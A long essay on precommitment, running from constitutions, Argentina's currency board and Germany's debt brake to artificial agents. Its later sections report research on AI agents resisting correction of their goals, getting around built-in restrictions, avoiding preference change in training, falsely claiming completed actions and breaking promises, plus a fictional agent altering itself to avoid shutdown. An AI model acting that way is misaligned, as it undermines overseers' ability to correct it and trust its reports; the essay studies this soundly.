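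If the prediction is right, a patient should decide before the first dose how long to keep taking the drug, while he still feels the craving it is meant to reduce. He could also write down how strong the craving is and give the note to whoever will be there when he wants to stop.

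## Do constitutions bind a people, or does something else hold them to the rules?

A patient who expects to want to stop his injections can leave a note with a friend and ask her to hold him to it. Many writers have described constitutions as notes that a people leaves for itself. A constitution lays down how a country makes its laws, overrides ordinary laws that conflict with it, and is usually harder to change than they are. Elster, in *Ulises revisitado*, traces the comparison with Ulysses back to the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who observed that kings tell their judges to show no favour to anyone, including the king. The twentieth-century economist Friedrich Hayek compared a constitution to an appeal from the people drunk to the people sober.

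### Binding others

In 1979 Elster thought the comparison between constitutions and individual self-binding was partly right. A people that could recall its representatives at any moment would keep reversing its plans, so he suggested that voters used periodic elections to protect themselves from their own impulsiveness. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, his friend and mentor, objected: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Even Ulysses restricted others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. By 2000, Elster considered Seip's claim too stark but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding.

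One of Elster's cases is the French constitution of 1791. In July 1789, Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting, and in September he summoned a regiment from Flanders. The assembly won that struggle, and the constitution barred the king from bringing soldiers within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king could veto laws but not the constitution, so the assembly restricted his options rather than its own.

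A majority can use a constitution to bind its opponents. If 51% of an assembly favours strong property rights but expects to lose its majority, it can write those rights into the constitution and require a two-thirds vote to remove them. The rights then survive until their supporters fall to a third of the votes.

Elster leaves lasting changes of preference out of his comparison because he sees no constitutional equivalent of Parfit's Russian nobleman, who signed away his estates for fear of losing his ideals. But the 51% resemble him closely. They don't expect to be tempted, and they want to stop people with different values from undoing their work. The main difference is that the nobleman gave up land that would have been his own, while the 51% mostly restrict other people.

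Elster also explains why a nation is not one large individual. A person who fears temptation has a part that plans ahead and can restrain the rest, but no group in society has a natural claim to speak for everybody. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) quotes him as writing that society has "neither an ego nor an id". There is also usually nobody outside the country who can hold it to its rules. International lenders can make breaking a promise expensive, but they can't make it impossible.

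Elster also found an error in his own reasoning about elections. A rule can have useful effects even if no one adopted it for that purpose. Voters never chose to give up the power to recall politicians at will, and it is more likely that politicians preferred not to be recalled. Even so, he thinks real self-binding occurs. In 1989 and 1990, Hungary's constituent parliament created a powerful court that could strike down parliament's own laws.

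### Rules that make choosing possible

*Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), by the political theorist Stephen Holmes, offers the best-known defence of constitutional self-binding. Holmes, who doesn't think voters resemble drunkards, compares constitutional rules with the rules of grammar, which let people say things they otherwise couldn't. Millions of people can't decide anything together until they have settled who votes, when, and how to count the votes. If each generation had to settle these matters again before deciding anything else, it would have less power over its own affairs. Holmes also defends some ordinary restrictions. A minimum-wage law can help workers by stopping them from accepting less, much as putting the alarm clock across the room helps someone get up by limiting what he can do in the morning.

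Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), accepts that a people needs procedures but denies that adopting them is self-binding. Ulysses wanted to prevent one particular act, whereas a voting rule allows any decision that wins the vote. Bills of rights prevent particular decisions, but Waldron argues that they don't fit the Ulysses story either, because the Sirens disabled Ulysses's judgment, while citizens who disagree with their ancestors about free speech or property have usually thought the matter through in good faith. If a country only feared moments of panic, it could instead require a delay before a law took effect.

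His other objection is that Ulysses's crew carried out an exact order, while judges have to decide what phrases such as "equal protection" mean. When a court strikes down a law, the citizens submit to the judges' opinion, which may differ from anything the founders had in mind.

Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, replies that people who never expect to be tempted may still have reason to bind themselves, simply because they think one procedure is more likely than another to reach good decisions. He starts from Condorcet's jury theorem, which seems to favour asking as many people as possible. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and votes independently, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always.

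Kis objects that voters' accuracy falls as their number grows. A single vote among millions almost never decides anything, so few people have a reason to study a tax bill. If shared misinformation lowers each voter's chance of being right to 48%, a majority of 1,001 voters is right only about 10% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Representatives have staff, time and a real chance of affecting the result. They also need votes from groups unlike their own, which gives them a reason to learn what those groups want.

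Kis then argues that Waldron's objections to courts also apply to the parliaments Waldron favours. Representatives are a tiny minority, may disagree with most citizens, and vote as they think best instead of following instructions. If disagreement and independent judgment make courts incompatible with self-government, they should count against parliaments too. This is a good reply to the claim that only people who fear temptation can bind themselves. It is a weaker defence of courts, because representatives have time and staff as judges do, which makes it harder to show that judges have an advantage.

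Both sides of the debate also face awkward consequences. Consani (2015), in *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy*, points out that if good results are what matter, Holmes would have to call a monarchy democratic as long as it protected everyone's rights. Waldron would have to accept a majority's vote to remove a minority's rights. Waldron can answer that only good-faith disagreement counts, but then someone has to decide which disagreements qualify. Estlund (2000) argues that any such theory must distinguish reasonable from unreasonable objections.

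Rothwell thinks both sides are wrong to assume that a commitment must be chosen by the people it binds. On her view, constitutional rules are undemocratic on purpose and still commit citizens who never agreed to them. Even if she is right, this does not explain why governments obey rules they would like to break.

### One peso, one dollar

Governments sometimes bind themselves because they want something from people who don't trust them. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, observes that a state that reliably repays its debts can borrow cheaply. By resisting the temptation to grant tax relief or issue paper money, it attracts lenders.

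Argentina's Congress bound the country's monetary policy by passing the Convertibility Law in March 1991, after average prices had risen by more than 2,000% in 1990. The law required the central bank to sell dollars at a fixed rate, which became one peso to the dollar when the new peso arrived in 1992, and to back the money it issued with reserves. The government could no longer pay its bills by printing money. By 1996 inflation was below 1%.

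The law was an ordinary statute that Congress could repeal by a simple majority, but repeal was hard because people had come to rely on it. Because a peso was always worth a dollar, families and firms that earned pesos borrowed in dollars. If the peso fell to a third of a dollar, someone who owed $10,000 would need 30,000 pesos to repay it instead of 10,000. Every new dollar loan made repeal more damaging, without any further decision by Congress. Voters also remembered the years before 1991. Fernando de la Rúa, who won the 1999 presidential election, promised in a campaign advertisement to keep one peso equal to one dollar.

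Argentina's economy had begun to shrink in 1998. With a fixed exchange rate, the country couldn't make its exports cheaper by letting the peso fall, and by late 2001 unemployment was above 18%. Savers began moving their money out of the banks. In August 2001 Congress tried to reassure them with another commitment, a law declaring bank deposits untouchable. In December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. President de la Rúa resigned that month after deadly riots, and in January 2002 Congress ended the fixed rate.

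The government also changed who paid the penalty. It converted most dollar bank loans into pesos at one to one, which spared borrowers, and dollar deposits at 1.40 pesos per dollar, with later adjustments for inflation. By late June a dollar cost about 3.8 pesos, so a saver who had deposited $1,000 was left with the equivalent of about $370 before any adjustment. The economy shrank by about 11% in 2002.

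Argentina's convertibility law lasted nearly eleven years with almost no legal protection against repeal, so the difficulty of repeal can't explain its survival. The cost of leaving and voters' fear of inflation explain it better, but neither could keep the law in place once the central bank ran short of dollars. The years after 2002 are a rough test of whether restraint outlasted the law. Inflation fell below 4% in 2003 but exceeded 200% in 2023. A decade of stable prices had not made later governments permanently reluctant to print money, though much else had changed in twenty years.

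### Germany's debt brake

Germany gave its rule much stronger legal protection. In 2009, a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats added a "debt brake" to the constitution. From 2016, the federal government could borrow no more than 0.35% of GDP a year, with adjustments for the business cycle. From 2020, the sixteen states could not borrow at all under normal conditions. Changing the rule takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber of parliament. The parties that passed it restricted their own future budgets as well as those of others, so Seip's remark only partly applies.

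The constitution lets parliament suspend the limit in an emergency, and parliament did so for every year from 2020 to 2023. In 2022 it also amended the constitution to allow a separate €100 billion fund for the armed forces. In November 2023, the Constitutional Court ruled that the government could not move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The judges had to decide what counted as a response to an emergency, which is the kind of judgment Waldron had in mind. The ruling left a gap in the budget, and a dispute over how to close the next gap helped bring down the government a year later.

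Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats campaigned on keeping the debt brake and won the election of 23 February 2025. Nine days later, Merz and the Social Democrats announced a plan to loosen it, citing doubts about American protection against Russia. They and the Greens would have 413 seats in the incoming Bundestag, the lower house, seven short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. So they put the amendment to the outgoing Bundestag, which passed it on 18 March by 512 votes to 206, one week before the new members took their seats.

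The amendment exempts defence and some other security spending above 1% of GDP from the limit. It also permits a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects over twelve years, and lets the states together borrow up to 0.35% of GDP a year. In November 2025 the Bundestag passed a federal budget for 2026 that brought planned new borrowing, including the special funds, to more than €180 billion. The old limit would have allowed about €15 billion in a normal year. Germany's Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, warned that much of the infrastructure money would replace spending already planned in the ordinary budget.

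The two-thirds rule gave voters little time to think again, since only two weeks separated the plan from the vote, but it determined whose consent was needed. The Greens gave theirs in return for €100 billion for the climate fund. The new exemptions now have the same protection the brake had, because restoring the old limit also takes a two-thirds majority. The government appointed a commission in 2025 to propose further reform, but until the next election any change needs votes from the Left party or the far-right AfD as well as from the parties that passed the last one.

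Whether Merz's supporters gave in to temptation depends on what they learned after the election. If the threat to Germany had grown, keeping the old debt brake would have been like making the gym member pay her forfeit in a week when she was right to stay at home. If the threat was already clear during the campaign, the promise to keep the brake looks more like a way of winning votes. Elster argues more generally that a constitution flexible enough not to become a suicide pact may be too flexible to prevent suicide.

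### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions don't last long. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, studied the constitutions of independent states since 1789 and estimated their life expectancy at about 19 years. Roughly one in five reaches the age of fifty. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years. He calculated that a new generation would be in the majority by then, and he thought the dead had no right to govern it.

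Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions that were reasonably easy to amend tended to survive longer, which is evidence against the idea that constitutions last because they are hard to change. People who can't change a clause they dislike may replace the whole document. Tocqueville feared this when he helped to draft the French constitution of 1848. According to Elster, he compared the French to madmen whom one shouldn't tie up, in case the ropes enraged them. The president overthrew that constitution less than four years later.

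Constitutions also lasted longer when more groups had taken part in writing them and when they went into more detail. Both findings fit the idea that a constitution survives because enough people have something to lose if it ends. But these are correlations, and a country peaceful enough to include many groups in the drafting might have kept any constitution.

Survival is also a poor measure of binding. A dictator can leave a constitution in place for decades while ignoring it. Even a government that follows its constitution can be less restricted than the text suggests. In Elster's example, when India's supreme court struck down laws as unconstitutional, parliament regularly responded by legally amending the constitution.

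### Rights with defenders

In a 2016 study of 186 countries, Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg examined whether governments behave differently when a right is in the constitution. They compared rights people exercise through organisations, such as forming unions and political parties or practising a religion, with rights people mostly exercise alone, such as free expression. Countries whose constitutions contained the organisational rights respected them better in practice. They found no such relationship for the individual rights, and in separate work they found no sign that constitutional bans on torture reduce torture.

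*How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) argues that constitutional rights work better when organizations can defend them. A union has members, money and lawyers, and it will cease to exist if the government ignores its rights. A man whom the police have silenced usually has no such resources. The constitution gives groups like unions a legal claim and a point to rally around, and the groups impose consequences on the government for violating it. Teenagers' pledges and Alcoholics Anonymous seemed to work in a similar way, because other people would notice if someone broke the commitment.

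Countries with strong unions may be more likely to write union rights into their constitutions, which would produce the same pattern even if the text had no effect. Chilton and Versteeg used several statistical methods to reduce this problem but couldn't remove it. Their null results are averages, so a ban on torture may still help in countries with independent courts, even if it does nothing elsewhere.

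### What keeps a rule alive

A rule may last because it is hard to change, because organised groups defend it, or because citizens value it for its own sake. Citizens might come to value it this way after living under it for a long time, as people may come to value exercise after repeated gym visits. The three explanations give different predictions about whether the rule will last when circumstances change.

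| What changes | If amendment costs protect the rule | If defenders protect it | If citizens value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal becomes easy | The rule soon goes | It stays while they are strong | It stays |
| The defenders lose power | It stays | It goes | It stays |
| Citizens' own party breaks it | They object only if it costs them | The defenders object | They object |

The US constitutional ban on alcohol took effect in 1920 and could be removed only with two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states. It lasted less than fourteen years, so a high bar for amendment can't save a rule that has lost enough support. By contrast, no law stopped presidents from serving more than two terms, yet none did until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940. Elster excludes such conventions from self-binding because they evolve without anyone deciding on them. Republicans in Congress then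 led the effort to make the convention a constitutional limit, which took effect in 1951. The limit looked like a clear case of binding others, but the first president it kept from running again was a Republican, Dwight Eisenhower.

An unusually clean test of whether behavior outlasts a restriction came in June 2013. Since 1965, several states, mostly in the South, had needed federal approval before changing their voting rules. The Supreme Court made that requirement unenforceable, and on the same day Texas announced that it would apply a voter identification law that the requirement had blocked. Texas had been under the requirement since 1975, yet its leaders behaved like Ruth, the gym member who stopped going when her forfeit ended.

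Evidence on whether citizens value the rules themselves is mixed. In survey experiments published in 2016, James Zink and Christopher Dawes found that Americans were more reluctant to support a change when it meant amending the constitution, whatever the change was. But in 2020 Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom proposed undemocratic measures such as ignoring court rulings. Only a small fraction abandoned a candidate they otherwise preferred over such a proposal. People may be attached to a constitution as a document and still not give up much to defend its rules against their own side.

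To separate the three explanations, researchers need to follow the same rule as its legal protection, its defenders and its public support change at different times. They would also need to ask citizens, before and after these changes, what they would give up to keep the rule. The German amendment allows a small test, because the states can now borrow after years in which they mostly could not. If their governments came to want balanced budgets during those years, some should leave the new allowance unused even when money is short and no court would stop them from borrowing.

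## Why might an artificial agent choose differently from a person?

If Germany's states came to want balanced budgets, they did so gradually, and no minister decided on it. A software agent might one day be able to change what it wants in a single step, by editing a file. AI theorists usually predict that such an agent would decline to do so and would work to keep its goals as they are. People seem to do the opposite when they take pills or join groups, hoping to change what they want.

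### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any advanced system able to improve itself would protect its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books but could acquire the goal of burning them through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. After the change, it would work against everything it now cares about, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

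An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the resulting tendency to preserve final goals "goal-content integrity", and he repeated the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument doesn't apply to subgoals, so an agent that wants paperclips will readily change its steel supplier. It also doesn't assume that the agent feels attached to its goals. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though most have good reason to.

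Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain how a paperclip-making agent would evaluate switching its goal to thumbtacks. It would judge both goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. If keeping its goal would lead to a million paperclips and switching would lead to a million thumbtacks, it would score keeping the goal at a million and switching at zero.

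Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might still change its final goals on purpose. The human cases in the table are rough parallels.

| Why change | What the agent might do | Nearest human case |
|---|---|---|
| Others can see its goals and react to them | Adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that partners will trust it | The seller who works himself into a rage to hold out for his price |
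| Others care what its goals are | Drop a goal that a powerful neighbour dislikes | A man who takes up his wife's religion to please her family |
| It has a final goal about its own goals | Become an agent that acts from compassion | A novice who wants to love God above everything |
| Storing a goal costs too much | Delete the part that covers a situation it will almost never meet | None that is close |

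Omohundro also lists cases in which an agent might change its own goals. He credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might add a desire to take revenge even when this would leave it worse off, and show that desire to an opponent to deter an attack. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a system that has become very poor might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and that a defeated military system would rather keep only some of its goals than be destroyed.

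Miller and colleagues explain the promise-keeping case with a game in which a woman called Alice can be nice or mean to an agent. Suppose her being nice is worth 10 to the agent, and it promises her a reward that would reduce its payoff by 3. Once she has been nice, the agent does better by breaking its promise (10 against 7). Alice foresees this and is mean, so the agent gets 0. If the agent first gives itself a dislike of breaking promises worth 4, cheating is worth only 6 to it, so it will keep its promise. Alice is then nice, and the agent ends up with 7 by its old goals. This is preference change used as a commitment device, as Elster described it, and the dislike serves the same purpose as a gym member's forfeit.

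Miller and colleagues think an agent has this reason to change its goals only if it needs good treatment from others and they can at least partly observe those goals. An agent that quickly became more powerful than everyone else wouldn't need to change them. At the other extreme, they suggest, competition among many equally powerful agents could force each to give up nearly all of its original goals to survive.

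### Which designs keep their goals

Whether an agent protects its goals also depends on how it evaluates the future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modelled an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action in the world and the utility function it will use from then on. They compared three designs. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goals, but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it chooses later. A realistic agent also uses its present goals, but foresees that its later self will act on any new goals it adopts.

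Their example is a chess program that receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose its expected average reward is 0.6 while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops trying, and each move's reward has 0.9 times the weight of the previous one. A steady reward of x is then worth x ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10x.

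| Design | Keeps its goal | Switches to "always 1" | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic program now has a perfect score and no longer tries to win at chess. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, its only goal is to survive so that nobody can change it back. The ignorant program might damage itself by accident.

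Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy never adopts one that does worse by its original goals. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. Bill Hibbard's earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered only agents that require a strict gain before they change themselves. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition, though they admit it is nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original goals.

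The theorem doesn't contradict Bostrom's exceptions, because its assumptions exclude most of them. The agent's observations can't depend on how it has changed itself, so no one like Alice can react to its new goals. Its utility function can't refer to such changes either, so it can't have goals about its own goals. The agent also knows exactly what each change will do. Language-model agents don't exactly fit any of the three designs, and only experiments can show how they behave.

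Even where the realistic design works, it has a serious drawback. If the designers have given the agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct the goal. If they have built it to learn its goals gradually, it has a reason to stop learning and keep its current goals.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether abandoning a goal would be a mistake. Suppose Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the wish to do so overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. On their view, she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time. A critic replies in an online discussion of the paper that Marian still wants the wall blue when she decides not to press the button, and that she is choosing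 something that will prevent it.

The critic is right about Marian, whose goal concerns the wall. But some goals concern only what a person does while she has them. A man who loses his taste for crosswords hasn't failed at his goal of solving them. So the argument for goal-content integrity is strongest for agents whose goals are about results in the world. In the same discussion, Southan says that he and his colleagues don't predict that agents will abandon their goals, and he accepts that there may be other reasons to expect agents to keep them.

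### Do people change their final goals?

The case of someone who takes naltrexone to lose his craving for alcohol is poor evidence that people willingly replace their final goals. He wants to drink for its own sake and is trying to stop wanting to, but his considered preference, both before and after the treatment, is to be sober. The treatment removes an obstacle to that preference. The cases of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, a member of Alcoholics Anonymous, and a gym member who hopes to start enjoying exercise are poor evidence for the same reason. They are all trying to bring an appetite they disown into line with an aim they already have.

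A gym member with present bias who expects to skip Thursday's visit has to bind herself to protect her present goals, either by restricting Thursday's options or by changing Thursday's preferences. Everitt's agents discount the future by the same factor at every step, so a realistic one that keeps its goals also agrees with its later selves and doesn't need to bind them. If the gym member could edit the weight she gives to the future, she would raise it from 0.5 to 1 starting tomorrow. She would leave today's weight alone because today she still favors the present.

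All this assumes that people have settled, considered preferences beneath their appetites. Michael Schrage denies this in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, a working paper from MIT's business school that builds on Schelling's work and on the economist Richard Thaler's model of a person as a planner and a doer. Schrage calls the idea of a sovereign self above the others "the oldest fiction in the literature". In his account, a self exists to the extent that it can bind the others. The midnight self is real because it overrides the morning's plans, and so is the planning self, because it makes commitments that override midnight's. On this view, when the man takes naltrexone, one of his selves overrides another and nothing is repaired. Whether his final goals have changed depends on which self we ask.

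Schrage still needs a way to decide whose instructions count. In one of his examples, a finance chief tells a software assistant to flag any contract renewal that costs over 5% more, then orders it at 11 p.m. to push one through. Schrage gives more authority to rules that someone wrote after reflection, at a distance from temptation, and with a willingness to be judged by the results. That is close to the definition of a considered preference, so he brings the layer of considered preferences back as a procedure. The procedure works sensibly for the finance chief and for most smokers. It helps less with Schelling's example of the girl who has trained herself not to eat, because she too may plan calmly and well in advance.

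Bostrom's example of a real change is someone who decides to have a child. She may not care much for children, yet she predicts that she will come to value this child for its own sake. Bostrom notes that she may already want to become a person who cares in this way, or want experiences that only parents have, in which case the new goal serves an old one. Pascal's unbeliever similarly goes to mass for his own happiness and, if the method works, ends up loving God for God's sake. Like the agent that came to dislike breaking promises, he acquires a new final goal because having it serves an old one.

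The theory fits Verbeek's example of Mark less well. Mark is eleven and expects to change his mind about girls, but he does nothing to prevent it. He cares how his life will go by the standards he will have at the time. This is a better reason to let his values drift than the one Bostrom suggests for people in general, that they don't know exactly what their values are. The hedonistic agent evaluates the future the same way, and this works for Mark because he can't choose to be delighted by everything. The Russian nobleman was closer to the realistic agent, because he judged his later life by the ideals he had at twenty.

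### Access, ropes, witnesses and copies

People have little direct access to their own desires, whereas a program could rewrite its standing instructions in less than a second. But instructions only partly determine a program's behaviour. In today's language models, behaviour also depends heavily on billions of numerical weights, and nobody yet knows how to find a goal among them and change it reliably. Omohundro expected that designers might hide a system's goals in a complicated algorithm, so that the system would first have to work out what they were. Until an agent can find and change its goals, giving itself new instructions may be more like making a New Year's resolution than changing its desires.

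The second difference is that an agent that controls its own computer may be able to remove any restriction it sets, whereas Odysseus couldn't untie himself. Omohundro thought that a capable system would treat every barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers made it feel something like nausea at the thought of changing its source code, it could build another program to do the forbidden calculations, or add a new layer of software and edit that instead. A restriction therefore needs an enforcer the agent can't outwit, and finding one gets harder as the agent becomes more capable.

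An agent that changes its goal may not need anything else to enforce the change, because it now has a reason to protect the new goal. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maker gives itself a concern for people so that its programmers won't turn it off. Later it searches itself for a hidden mechanism its earlier self might have left to change it back, and briefly considers destroying itself to prevent this. The story is fiction, but the behavior follows from goal-content integrity. People find it easy to restrict their options and hard to make a change of desire last. A very capable agent that could edit its goals might find it hard to restrict its options and easy to make a change of desire last.

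Commitments between agents also depend on whether others can verify them. Engineers can in principle inspect a program, whereas nobody could look inside a teenager who signed a virginity pledge. Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their goals openly could use this to enforce deals with one another. However, an agent that gives itself a dislike of breaking promises may be able to delete it later. A realistic agent, which judges changes to its goals by its current goals, wouldn't want to, but others would need to know that it was designed this way or that something outside it prevented the deletion. If its goals lay in the weights of a neural network, they would have to judge it mostly by its behaviour, as people judge each other.

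Finally, software can be copied and restarted. Bostrom points out that an agent that can copy itself exactly has less reason to preserve any particular copy, and may care more about the survival of its goals. Copying makes binding harder, since giving up a password achieves nothing if a copy of the agent still has it. A restart can also erase a resolution that the agent hasn't saved. But copies would make the persistence test much better. Researchers could copy an agent before restricting it, lift the restriction later, and compare the two. Economists can't copy a gym member, so they have to compare groups of different people.

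### What would carry over to software

The nearest counterpart of a commitment contract for an artificial agent is a deposit of money, computing time or access that a third party returns only if the agent meets a target. As with people, a penalty that was slightly too small would be worse than none, and the behaviour would probably stop when an effective penalty ended. But there is less reason to expect agents to need such contracts for their own sake. Designers need not build in the present bias that people have, though a system trained on human writing might pick up something like it. The extra effort of smokers who stood to lose their own $150 may also depend on human feelings about loss. An agent without present bias would mainly sign a contract to reassure someone else, as a builder does by posting a bond.

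Habit has two counterparts in artificial agents, one for each meaning of the word. An agent that saves a working procedure can do the same task with less effort next time, like Omar at the gym, and its goals don't change. An agent that trains on records of its own past actions may come to repeat them whenever the setting looks familiar, like Ines. The second kind of agent could reproduce the stale popcorn result by continuing an action that no longer serves any purpose. The timing of human habits should not carry over to agents, because a saved procedure doesn't fade. If the habit stock in the gym example didn't fade either, five paid visits would be enough instead of eight, and no number of missed weeks would bring the woman back to where she started.

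The simplest counterpart to a vow is a written promise in the agent's standing instructions. On its own, it might hold no better than the 10% Pledge does for most people. Other people's influence seems to explain much of the success of human vows, and it should carry over if partners can see what the agent does and are free to stop dealing with it. Guilt and fear of embarrassment may have no equivalent in a program. But an agent could make itself value keeping its word as an end in itself, which most people who make a vow can only hope to do.

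An artificial agent's version of a new identity might be a role description in its instructions, such as "careful accountant". Like a human identity, the description could cover situations nobody planned for. But the voter experiments give reason to doubt that a label alone would have much effect, and the agent has nothing like the sponsors and friends that people gain by joining Alcoholics Anonymous. Later instructions can also replace the role.

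Disulfiram's counterpart is the nausea that Omohundro imagined building into a machine. The machine could get around it by using another program, much as patients avoid the drug's threat by skipping their pills, so it would need supervision as they do. Engineers can do something closer to what semaglutide does by adding a signal to a neural network's internal activity while it runs, which strengthens or weakens some of its responses. When they remove the signal, the old responses return, as hunger seems to have done in patients switched to a placebo. But patients may learn something during months of drinking less, whereas a network whose weights and stored records stay the same would keep nothing. Vomiting and other side effects are purely biological, as is the slow clearing of a drug from the body.

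A constitution for software would be a set of rules that overrides ordinary instructions and that the agent can't amend alone. The AI company Anthropic already uses the word for the document of principles it trains its Claude models on. The company decides what that document says, which fits Seip's remark that people in politics only try to bind others. Schrage proposes that people write similar charters for their software assistants. When the finance chief gives his late-night order, the assistant records the conflict and asks him to settle it, instead of obeying or refusing. The software then keeps a person's commitment, which is the role the nobleman gave his wife.

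Constitutional rights seem to work better when organised groups defend them, and this may be the most useful finding for anyone designing rules for agents. A thousand copies of one agent wouldn't provide this protection, because if one came to want the rule gone, the others might well want the same thing. The power to block changes would have to lie with people, or with agents that have different goals, and they would need to have something to lose if the rule disappeared.

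## What have language-model agents done with their own commitments?

Most of the limits on artificial agents today come from the people who build and run them. A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to work towards a goal over many steps, and it can use tools such as web search or a calendar. Developers train the model, which shapes how it tends to behave, and whoever runs the agent decides which tools and files it may use. Neither is self-binding, because an agent binds itself only if it takes the step itself, for example by setting a reminder or writing a note for its next session.

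Some agents have limits of both kinds. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that begins each session with no memory except what its files contain. One file describes its persona, tells it to keep its memory files up to date, and ends with an instruction not to modify the persona file. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that may rewrite its own code, prompts and identity profile, but may not delete the core principles of its constitution or delay its operator's emergency stop. Those principles bind the agent in Seip's sense, because somebody else chose them. A rule that the agent added to its own profile could be self-binding. Researchers have also found evidence that some models act to avoid having their preferences changed by training.

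### Promises with nothing behind them

A chatbot that offers to remind its user of something tomorrow usually can't do it, because it won't run again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty when nothing in the agent's tools or settings could carry it out. They gave four fairly small models that anyone can download 293 requests that invite a promise, such as a request for a reminder to pay the rent. In some versions of the experiment, the model had a scheduler, a memory store or a way to pass a case to human staff.

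When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their responses failed. The model made an empty promise in 37.2% of all responses and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. In most of the other responses, the model said it couldn't do what was asked or told the user how to get it done another way.

Tang and colleagues separate promises that fail because the agent lacks an ability from promises that fail because it has no way to act later. An agent without an email tool can never send the summary it promised. An agent that promises a reminder for tomorrow morning could write one, but nothing will start it running then. The table gives the results for a general assistant.

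| What the agent had | Responses that failed | Promises empty because it couldn't act later | Promises empty because it lacked an ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% | 54.8% | 43.9% |
| A scheduler | 14.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% |
| A memory store | 28.8% | 59.5% | 3.8% |
| Access to human staff | 23.7% | 27.1% | 28.9% |

Each tool mostly removed the failures it could fix but not the others. Models with a scheduler, for example, still promised to send emails they had no way to send. Some promises were empty because they depended on other people, as when a model said a colleague would call back but had no way to ask one. These made up about 1% of promises when the model was a general assistant without tools, and 27% when it played a customer support agent.

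A model that calls the scheduler binds itself, because the call makes a later run happen. When the models had a scheduler, they called it in 54.8% of responses. But for 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call, they did not make the call, even after Tang and colleagues excluded replies that mainly asked the user for details.

Telling the models plainly when they would run cut the failure rate to 25.0% when they had no tools but made no difference when they had a scheduler. A stricter instruction, to call the right tool or say no, removed most failures when they had no tools. With a scheduler, it mainly made models refuse more reminders that they could have set. Having a checker flag bad replies for the model to rewrite worked better, but the rewrite couldn't add a missing tool call, so the user got an honest reply but no reminder.

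OpenAI's much more capable GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses without tools, mostly because it declined or told users what to do themselves. However, Tang and colleagues also used it to judge all the replies, including its own. People who checked a sample of the small models' replies disagreed with about three in ten of the failures it had flagged, which puts the true rate for the small models at 31.5% or more. Models also failed about twice as often on requests the researchers wrote from templates as on requests taken from real voice-assistant commands.

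These empty promises differ from the broken vows of teenagers or lapsed donors, who could have kept their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports behavior closer to those broken vows, with leading models easily breaking public promises when doing so serves their interest. Alice feared the agent would do the same in Miller and colleagues' game.

### Settling on an action

Researchers also use "commitment" for the point after which an agent's decision no longer changes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* using gpt-oss-20b, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model had to move through a grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction.

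Typically, the model's preferred direction changed six times, then stayed the same from about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also put its choice into words, it had nearly always settled on that choice earlier, usually by several hundred words or word fragments. A reader of the reasoning would therefore have thought the question was open for longer than it was.

Models often abandoned an action they had settled on when their reasoning was edited. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning that said the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the model's choice if it had given less than a 70% probability to the action it would otherwise have taken. Even when that probability was 95% or more, the added sentence changed the choice in 62.5% of cases, compared with about 10% for a neutral sentence.

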